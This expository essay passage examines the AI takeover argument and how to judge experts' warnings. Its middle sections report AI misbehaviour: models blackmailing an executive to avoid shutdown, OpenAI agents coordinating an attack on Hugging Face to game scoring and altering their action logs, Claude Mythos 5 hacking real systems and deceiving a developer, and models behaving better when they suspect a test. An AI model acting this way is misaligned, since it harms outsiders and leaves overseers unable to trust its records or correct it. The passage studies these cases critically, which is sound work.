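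There was also no comparison group, and Soares was helping to assess the effect of his own talk. The results are reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can change newcomers' minds, at least for that evening. They do not show how much of the change came from Soares's reasons and how much from his confidence.

### Whether the label still matters

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of adults said "too fast" and only 8% said "too slowly".

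Decades of films about murderous machines have not made the danger seem too ridiculous for most people to worry about. But the polls cannot show whether people would worry more or less without those films. They might worry less because the danger would be harder to imagine, or more because it would not seem like entertainment.

People can also express concern about a warning without fully believing it. A student who expected machines to take over in 150 years could truthfully tell a pollster that AI might threaten human survival and still see no reason to act now. A label that has little effect on the public could still affect policymakers in Washington. The senior Democrat who dismissed Jacob Coxon's warning was judging the speaker's credibility, which neither poll measured.

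## Whether the behaviour of AI systems bears out the argument

Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off, was a thought experiment. Researchers can now watch what real AI agents do when someone plans to replace them or gives them a task they cannot finish. These observations test some premises of the takeover argument better than others. For example, an agent breaking its instructions to reach a goal is evidence of misalignment, but it hardly shows that AI could overpower a government.

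### Blackmail in an invented company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic in June of that year, describes the best-known tests of this kind. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of email at an invented firm. In the main scenario, the model's instructions gave it the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different goal.

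Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between goals. Instructions that forbade such behaviour reduced it but did not end it.

The setting was very artificial. Lynch and colleagues deliberately closed off gentler options and put the affair and the shutdown close together in a small set of emails. They had seen no such blackmail in real use. The 96% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an AI office assistant would blackmail its employer in practice. But the result does show that the safety training of 2025 did not reliably prevent blackmail when it was the obvious way to protect a goal.

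### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known flaws in software. Each agent had instructions to use one particular flaw, but the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. Many agents therefore had an impossible task.

Three outside investigators, two of them from METR, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model. Most or all of the others were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

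The agents organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, while others recruited volunteers and agreed on rules for vetoing a plan. The investigators think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. But it was not always well run. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and went ahead when it received no objections.

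Most of the agents seem to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. The table lists the motives that an AI analysis found in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
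| Credentials or shared infrastructure in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed an automated judge would read the record of their actions and disqualify any answer they had reached improperly. OpenAI was not using such a judge, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, which does not fit Yann LeCun's remark that they did exactly what they had been asked to do. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed some restraint. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

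Several agents also put helping the others ahead of their own survival. They agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs but give the others useful results. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small, successful alterations. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated judge and rarely mentioned hiding from people. But people rely on the same records, so a successful alteration could mislead them too.

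OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, and the investigators agreed with the company to leave out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The investigation supports the first claim but can't establish the second, which is a forecast.

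### Anthropic's own incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

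Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude said it believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have relied on Claude's word alone. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that they might be real but continued at about the same rate. Of these signs, only an unambiguous statement that the system was live made it stop. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when given just before the next action, but only 40% when given three steps earlier.

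The other models were less persistent. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the attack was authorised, and in replays it stopped completely when the operator told it that it had no permission. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. A research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name. That may have been luck, since it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays.

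Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. It was assessing its own products, but it has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to investigate independently.

These findings do not cover a fifth incident, which happened during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In this case the model did deceive someone, using invented identities to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

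### Recklessness and wanting power

An AI system that bypasses a security control to finish an assigned task is acting recklessly, which is different from pursuing power as a goal of its own. The two might look the same at first. The difference shows in whether the system keeps seeking power once the task is finished, or once someone offers it a way out of the task.

Anthropic replayed the incident in which the research model's original target had gone offline, this time with instructions that allowed the model to abandon an impossible task without penalty. Each replay started at the point where the model discovered the problem, and the model quit within four steps every time. A system that wanted access to other people's computers as an end in itself would have had reason to carry on.

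This is reassuring about these agents, but the takeover argument depends on an agent having a goal that lasting control would serve, not on it loving power. A hacking exercise ends when the agent finds a hidden piece of data, and control of the world would be of no use to it after that. An instruction to keep increasing a company's profits has no such end. The incidents do not show what an equally reckless but far more capable agent would do with an open-ended goal.

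### Whether the models were acting out stories

Language models learn to predict text that includes many stories in which a threatened computer schemes to survive. The blackmail test resembles those stories, with a machine about to be shut down, a deadline, and a guilty secret revealed early on, which readers of fiction would expect to matter later. A model could write the blackmail email because that is how such a story continues, even if it has nothing resembling a wish to survive. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a similar criticism of Anthropic's tests in *the void* (2025), arguing that the scenarios were unconvincing fiction and that the model was playing the part written for it.

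On this view, the 96% figure measures how strongly the emails suggest a plot. This is a good objection, and the blackmail results cannot rule it out.

Anthropic's "Teaching Claude Why" (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) has since reported that training older Claude models on stories of AIs behaving well reduced their misbehaviour. This makes it more plausible that stories of AIs behaving badly had encouraged it. But other kinds of training worked too. A model trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas saw its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fall to about zero, and training on documents explaining how Claude should act, and why, also helped. The experiments show that stories are one influence among several, and training on good stories could have worked even if bad stories had not caused the misbehaviour.

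Fiction explains the Hugging Face attack less well, since few films are about machines that cheat in an exam. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which suggests that they were trying to get a passing score, something their training had probably rewarded. Some of their language sounded like a film or a game. One agent wrote "We've found other agents!" and another asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". Stories may have influenced how the agents worked together, though an OpenAI researcher suggested that they did so because the company had trained them to collaborate in some situations.

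The behaviour would still be harmful even if AI systems were only imitating fiction. An executive who receives a blackmail threat is no better off if the AI that sent it was following a plot, and neither is a company whose database an agent entered while playing a rogue AI.

If a model misbehaved because it was imitating fiction, that would still matter for predicting and preventing the behaviour. Developers could change the stories in the training data and avoid prompts that resemble the opening of a thriller. They might also expect the behaviour to stop when the scene changed, or the model to copy a villain's mistakes along with its plans. But some fictional machines feign obedience until they are strong enough to rebel. A capable model that imitated one of these well could be as hard to catch as a model that had worked out the strategy for itself.

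### Whether the models were behaving for a test

A model may also produce the behaviour it predicts will pass a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure does not show that the model was convinced of this, or that it acted differently as a result.

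Anthropic measures the share of audit transcripts in which readings of a model's internal activity link its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives this share as 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. The post criticises Anthropic for not saying whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

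In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test. If the model behaved better because it detected a test, such tests make models look safer than they are.

Suppose a model misbehaves half the time, except when it suspects it is being tested, in which case it never does. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, it will misbehave in only 2% of them. Someone who ran 20 tests would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

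In some of the hacking incidents, by contrast, the model wrote that its targets were simulated and attacked them anyway. This is less of an excuse because the belief does not appear to have been sincere. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, found that in simulated reruns Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

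In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects that changes in training caused the improvement. But according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being evaluated.

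### Which premises the evidence supports

The first premise, that people will build agents better than the best humans at work that brings power, has partial support. The July agents broke into a real technology company within days. But they also misunderstood how their test was scored and wasted enormous effort as a result. The incidents provide little evidence about how well agents can strategise or persuade people on a large scale.

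The evidence most strongly supports the second premise, that some agents will pursue goals their makers did not intend. Models from competing companies knowingly went beyond their instructions, and the hacking incidents harmed outsiders. This behaviour supports the premise whatever its cause, because neither company wanted it. However, the unintended goal was usually to get a passing score, which is very different from a lasting goal of the agent's own.

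The evidence for the third premise, instrumental convergence, is mixed. Agents collected credentials and computing resources because these were useful for a task, and Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency. Evidence that agents avoid shutdown comes mainly from the blackmail tests, where imitation is a serious alternative explanation. In July some agents gave up their own runs. That is compatible with the theory, which treats survival only as a means to other goals, but it counts against the idea that today's models try to survive in all circumstances.

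These incidents do not establish the fourth premise, that the more capable side can usually get its way. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers. Most of them stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of the remaining agents noticed that they had lost access and waited. To turn a break-in into lasting control, the agents would have had to keep running without OpenAI's computers, resist every attempt to remove them, and make people depend on them or obey them. They were not trying to do any of this, so their failure is not strong evidence that a later system couldn't.

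As for the fifth premise, people did correct the problem, but slowly. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage at OpenAI. The company investigated, paused some tests and erased the agents' messages, then restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were communicating again. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic did not discover one of its incidents, from January, until August. In each case the developers still had time to recover because the agents had no lasting control over anything.

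### What would count against the argument

Carlsmith points out that a misaligned agent might behave well until it has a better chance of succeeding. This makes the argument hard to test, because both good and bad behaviour can fit it. Some observations would still count against the argument.

The second premise would look much weaker if this kind of overreach fell steadily over several generations of models until it was vanishingly rare, even as models became more capable and took on longer tasks. The fall would have to reflect fewer attempts, not just developers blocking more of them. The evidence would have to come from ordinary use, where there are fewer signs that a model is being tested, and independent investigators would need access to the records.

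Researchers could also give capable agents open-ended goals and an easy, apparently unobserved chance to gain resources or prevent a shutdown. If the agents kept declining, and tools for reading their internal activity showed no sign that they suspected a test, that would be evidence that instrumental convergence does not describe the systems people build. It would also be encouraging if agents reported one another's misconduct to humans, since none did so in July.

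Developers could test whether AI systems seize resources or resist shutdown because they have read about rebellious AI. They could train two otherwise identical models, one of them without stories or discussions of rebellious AI, then give both the same long training on difficult tasks. If only the model that had read this material went on to behave this way, the material would be the main cause, and developers could address it. If both models did, critics could no longer attribute the behaviour to science fiction.

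## Whether expertise in one field makes a warning credible in another

Few people can check a theorem about power-seeking or read the logs of 1,200 AI agents, so most have to decide whom to believe. Those who have warned about AI include a cosmologist, a philosopher, the head of a car company and a rocket company, and two of the three scientists known as the "godfathers of AI". The third, Yann LeCun, calls the idea of human extinction by AI "preposterously ridiculous". As UnHerd points out, people can always find an eminent expert who agrees with what they already think.

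### What the forecast requires

A forecast of AI takeover draws on at least five kinds of knowledge, and no single profession covers them all.

| Subject | A question the forecast depends on | Who is likely to know most |
|---|---|---|
| How AI works | Can developers tell what goals a system has picked up in training? | Machine-learning researchers |
| Where AI is heading | When could AI do most AI research? | Laboratory staff, and people who track computing power and test results |
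| How goal-directed systems behave | When does an agent gain by resisting shutdown? | Decision theorists, philosophers and alignment researchers |
| How institutions respond | Would a government switch off a profitable system after an accident? | Political scientists, historians and regulators |
| How to forecast | How far should a long chain of uncertain steps lower one's confidence? | Statisticians and experienced forecasters |

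The founders of the field know a lot about the first two subjects, but the forecast also depends heavily on the others. For example, Carlsmith's premise that a damaging failure would grow into a total one depends on armies, banks and power companies as well as on AI. Forty years of training neural networks does not prepare someone to judge that premise.

Rejecting the forecast can take less knowledge than making it. The argument for takeover has five premises, and someone who gives each a 63% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about a 10% chance of takeover. A sceptic could accept four of those figures and still bring the result below 1% by showing that the remaining premise has less than about a 6% chance. That requires expertise in only one subject, but very strong evidence.

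### Epistemic trespassing

Epistemic trespassing means judging questions in a field where one lacks expertise. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Experts can still be wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, but many of his views were mistaken.

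Ballantyne's main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace. Pauling later claimed, in a campaign paid for by vitamin manufacturers, that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When researchers tested this and found no such effects, he accused the medical establishment of fraud.

Pauling crossed an obvious boundary, but Ballantyne thinks people more often trespass without noticing, when they take on what he calls "hybridized questions", which need evidence or skills from several fields. To find out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will take over is also a hybridized question, so almost everyone with a confident opinion about it, sceptics included, is trespassing on some field.

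Experts who make claims outside their field can offer three defences: the other field has nothing relevant to add, their own evidence settles the matter, or their skills carry over. Ballantyne dismisses astrology on the first ground but warns that researchers are too quick to dismiss other fields this way. The second defence is hard to believe when well-informed people still disagree about the question.

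He expects the third defence to be the most common, and psychologists have tested it. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. In another study, about three-quarters of pupils answered with a number when researchers told them that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was.

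Skills transfer better between closely related fields. When historians and high-school students interpreted conflicting accounts of the Battle of Lexington, specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still did better than the students. By the same reasoning, a machine-learning researcher's skills should transfer better to alignment than a cosmologist's. Predicting what Congress will do is far outside both of their fields.

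Ballantyne thinks experts can still contribute to questions outside their field. They can investigate a question without claiming to know the answer, or say what would follow if another field established some fact. They can also work with someone from the other field, and he suggests that perhaps "we should never trespass alone". Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers, meaning experts who judge questions outside their field, have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but that they must also know when to defer and to whom.

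Who counts as an outsider can depend on how a field is defined. In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. LeCun is an outsider to AI safety if it is a field of its own, but if it is just a branch of machine learning, the outsiders are the philosophers who founded it.

### Laureates and physicists outside their fields

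Other science laureates besides Pauling have fallen for bizarre ideas. *Nobelists Gone Wild* (Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues, 2021) surveyed several cases and concluded that critical thinking is often specific to a subject and surprisingly independent of general intelligence. Kary Mullis, who won the chemistry prize for a method of copying DNA, denied that HIV causes AIDS and that CFCs damage the ozone layer, according to Outlook Business' *Bane of intelligence*.

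Such cases prove that a brilliant scientist can be badly wrong about another subject, but not that this is common. Understand Reality Through Science (2020) quotes a concession from an article on the "Nobel Disease" that people can easily pick cases to suit their hypothesis. Someone who wanted the opposite conclusion could pick Luis Alvarez. He had already won the Nobel Prize in physics when he helped to show that an asteroid had probably killed the dinosaurs, whose extinction is also Ballantyne's example. However, Alvarez worked with a geologist, his son Walter.

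Physicists have also used their standing to dismiss a real danger. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2011) describes a loose group of senior scientists, well connected in politics and industry, who spent decades casting doubt on established findings. One was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who later directed a biomedical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. In 1984 he founded the George C. Marshall Institute with an astrophysicist, Robert Jastrow, and a nuclear physicist, William Nierenberg. The Los Angeles Times' *Seeds of doubt against climate science* (2010) reports that they set it up to defend President Reagan's missile shield. The institute later disputed climate science. NYU's review of the book, also titled *Merchants of Doubt*, attributes the resistance to a belief that regulation would threaten capitalism and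 hasten a slide into socialism.

People who fear AI sometimes compare sceptics to the physicists who contradicted climate scientists, and sceptics could as easily compare Hawking to them. Both comparisons are weak. Climate scientists had decades of measurements and largely agreed about what they showed, so an outsider who contradicted the field was probably wrong. AI researchers have no comparable measurements of takeover risk, and they disagree about how large it is.

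### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice who could check an expert's claims directly would not need the expert. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone in this position could still have good reason to trust one expert over another, and listed five kinds of evidence:

1. **Arguments.** Even a listener who cannot judge the details may notice that one expert has an answer to every objection while the other has none. This suggests greater expertise. A quick and confident manner is much weaker evidence, because people can rehearse it.
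2. **Agreement.** Other experts may support one side.
3. **Credentials.** Degrees, posts and ratings show what other experts thought of someone's training and competence.
4. **Interests.** Goldman cites a review of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies had sponsored.
5. **Track record.** An ordinary person cannot calculate the date of an eclipse but can see whether one happens on the day the astronomer named.

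Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get for deciding whom to trust. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers, so novices have to look at how well people have forecast other things, such as the progress of AI.

Goldman's conclusion was mixed, and some philosophers are more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether a novice can reliably settle a dispute between experts by assessing how trustworthy they are.

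### What another signature adds

Goldman's most useful point for open letters is that more people agreeing doesn't always add evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice has heard the guru, the agreement of a thousand followers gives the novice no further evidence, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

Let *H* mean that the danger is real, *X* that one person signs a letter about it, and *Y* that a second person signs too. The second signature is further evidence of danger only if

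$$P(Y \mid X, H) > P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)$$

A second signature adds evidence only if, given the first, it is more likely when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose the first signature, like the retired scientist's warning in the earlier example, raises a reader's estimate from 5% to about 14%. The effect of the second depends on who signs.

| Second signatory | Chance of signing if the danger is real | Chance of signing if it is not | Reader's new estimate |
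|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Copies the first 40% of the time, whatever the truth | 40% | 40% | 14% |
| Checks the first person's reasons but misses some errors | 80% | 40% | 24% |
| Studies the question independently | 90% | 30% | 32% |

The second row is the least obvious. This person defers to no one and often disagrees with the first, but the disagreements are unrelated to the truth, so the signature is still worthless as evidence.

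Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add to the first. The second person might reach it by a separate route, as when two laboratories run different experiments. Or they might listen to the first person's reasons, think of objections the first had missed, and find that the reasons survive them. Yoshua Bengio did some of each. He adopted Hinton's argument about shared learning but also tested ChatGPT himself. His signature on the 2023 statement therefore adds to Hinton's, though less than a wholly independent one would.

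Ten independent signatories like the one in the last row would raise a reader's estimate from 5% to more than 99.9%. Hundreds of professors signed the 2023 statement, yet hardly anyone thinks it proves the danger is real, which shows that people assume the signatories had little independence from one another. Many professors presumably signed because Hinton and Bengio had. The signatures of Prince Harry and Steve Bannon on the 2025 statement show that the worry has spread widely across politics and public life, but neither man is likely to have noticed a flaw that the scientists missed.

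A letter also leaves out everyone who read it and declined to sign. Goldman argues that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. He would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if the creationists outnumbered the biologists. Sceptics' opinions also count for less when they aren't independent, so someone who calls the danger science fiction because LeCun does adds no evidence beyond LeCun's own opinion.

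In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. A follower who chose the guru carefully may be an exception. If a well-informed engineer compared Hinton's and LeCun's records and decided to defer to Hinton, that choice could be evidence even if the engineer then adopted all of Hinton's opinions.

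### Five people and the tests

Stephen Hawking was within his field when he said that no physical law prevents machines from surpassing the brain. He could not learn from cosmology how a trained network acquires goals, or when superintelligence might arrive. But he followed Ballantyne's advice by writing his 2014 article with co-authors who included Stuart Russell, who had written a leading AI textbook. The article's claims about AI were therefore as credible as Russell was, and Hawking's name mostly brought it readers. People can easily mistake fame for a credential. In a 2017 article on AI, Clarke and Eddy, two former national security officials, called Hawking a Nobel laureate, though he never won the prize.

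Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. He argues that digital models can pool what they learn by sharing weights, and his argument is detailed enough for other specialists to check. He had also left Google before he gave most of his warnings. By his own account, he has predicted timing poorly, and he used to think superintelligence might take a century. His estimate of the chance of extinction also depends on how governments and companies will behave, which is outside the expertise that won him the prize.

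Elon Musk has a strong track record in a different field. One of his companies lands and reuses rockets, and, as Goldman says of the Moon landings, nobody finds the right steps for that by luck. Musk also co-founded OpenAI, so he knows something about how AI companies behave under competition. But he was publicly recommending Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, so his warning is not independent of Bostrom's, and he owns an AI business. His warning therefore adds little evidence for someone who has already heard Bostrom and Hinton.

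**Nick Bostrom** is a philosopher, and the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence belong at least partly to philosophy. His credentials matter less than the others' because a patient reader can check these arguments for mistakes. He was further from his own field when he wrote about how people might build superintelligence. His book discussed several routes, including simulated brains and genetically enhanced people, whereas today's systems came from training networks on text. UnHerd's writer, who shares much of Bostrom's worry, admits that language models do not seem to be the "relentlessly goal-driven" machines that people pictured a decade ago.

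Yann LeCun knows as much about neural networks as Hinton, so their credentials on that subject don't favor either side. They disagree more about what a capable system would do and whether engineers would make it safe in time, and neither has won a prize for work on those questions. LeCun also worked for Meta for years, which gave him an interest of his own. His point about the urge to dominate does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence, and Hinton has not shown that the guardrails LeCun proposes would fail.

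A novice who applied all five tests would not find Hinton or LeCun more credible than the other. They would have good reason to believe both men about how neural networks learn, but much less reason to believe either man's estimate of the probability of extinction.

### Experts whom officials ignored

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy studied the opposite mistake, failing to listen to someone who was right. They call such people Cassandras, after the woman in Greek myth who could see the future but was never believed. Clarke, once the White House's counter-terrorism chief, had been among the officials most worried about al-Qaeda before September 2001. The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* describes one Cassandra, Ivor van Heerden of Louisiana State University, who modelled storm surges and concluded that New Orleans's levees could not withstand a hurricane as powerful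 as Katrina. Another, Harry Markopolos, went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times with calculations showing that Bernie Madoff was running a fraud. According to Big Think, he was talking to lawyers, who did not understand the calculations.

Clarke and Eddy list 24 criteria for recognising a Cassandra, under four headings:

- **The person giving the warning** is a recognised expert who relies on data, feels a personal duty to speak and has typically never predicted a disaster before.
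- **The decision-makers** have other plans, cannot follow the science, or are unsure whose job it is to act.
- **The issue** is huge, complex or outlandish, or nothing like it has happened before.
- **The critics** reject the warning without finding anything wrong with the data.

Outlandishness is on the list because it makes people ignore a warning. Clarke says people laugh at the danger from asteroids partly because they have seen Bruce Willis blow one up in a film. Outlandishness might explain why people ignore a true warning, but it does not help to identify one, since false warnings can sound outlandish too. Several of the other criteria have the same limitation.

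*Warnings* gives little support to warnings from famous outsiders. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke says a Cassandra must be an acknowledged expert in the field of the warning, and that such people ask their colleagues to prove them wrong. Yet for the chapter on AI, he and Eddy chose Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fits this description poorly. AI risk has been Yudkowsky's life's work, so he did not discover the danger unexpectedly in his data, and he told them that nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive. Hinton, a recognised expert with no history of predicting disasters, would have been a better match a few years later. But even he has no model like van Heerden's, which could simulate a storm hitting a real city's levees.

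Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) corrects Clarke and Eddy's claim that nearly every expert expects an intelligence explosion within 70 years. The reviewer says that fewer than half do, and suspects that the two confused an intelligence explosion with human-level AI. The reviewer also tried the criteria on several other warnings and kept arriving at "a firm 'maybe'".

Clarke and Eddy began with disasters and looked for someone who had predicted them. If 1,000 respected, data-driven experts each warned of a catastrophe and ten were right, someone using this method would find the ten and miss the other 990, who might have had all the same traits. A Penn Gazette reader made a similar point, imagining a blogger who forecasts an economic collapse in every major city and is bound to be right about a few.

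### What AI researchers know about the argument

Experts on AI may be novices about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with professional experience, published papers or graduate training in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

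Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, then each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

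| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
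| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups had similar views on whether AI would try to preserve itself but differed widely on whether people could switch it off. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about human control, which machine-learning courses don't cover.

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which is too low.) But half of all respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so some had evidently met the idea, or worked it out, without learning the term for it.

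Others were rejecting the version of AI risk shown in films. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that AI would "develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies". This respondent may never have considered the argument researchers actually make.

### Whether knowledge causes concern

People who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The link is modest, since familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

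Worry could also lead people to study the subject, as it did for David Krueger. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came through a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also funded the survey, and people who think the risk is imaginary seldom apply for such fellowships. Only about ten safety researchers took part, but a small group that both knows the terms and worries a great deal can produce much of a weak correlation. People who know a lot about astrology are probably more likely to believe in it too, but that doesn't show that sceptics doubt it because they know too little.

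In Field's reading experiment, each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

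If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, a good explanation should have reduced it. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also very different from knowing the research. At Harvard, an hour of argument did change newcomers' views, though that event had no comparison group.

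Both explanations are probably partly true, but neither fits everyone. LeCun and Steven Pinker have heard the argument many times and still reject it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by surveying students before they choose a specialism and again some years later, or by randomly assigning willing machine-learning researchers to a long course that included the best sceptical work.

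The answer affects how much weight to give the near-unanimity of safety researchers. If mostly worried people enter a field, its members will agree about the danger whatever their research finds, and by Goldman's reasoning the hundredth member's opinion adds little to the first's. People who changed their minds after studying the evidence are more informative, and they have moved in different directions. Hinton and Bengio became more worried after ChatGPT. A researcher at a large AI company told UnHerd that language models had made him much less concerned about AI going out of control and more concerned about how people would use it.

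## What surveys and forecasts of experts show

Measuring how common the worry is among AI researchers requires surveying people across the field, not only those who work on AI safety. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, sent a survey to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,778 replies, making it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

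### What the researchers answered

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results in 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They had asked about extinction in four ways, giving each participant the first question in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random.

| What people estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
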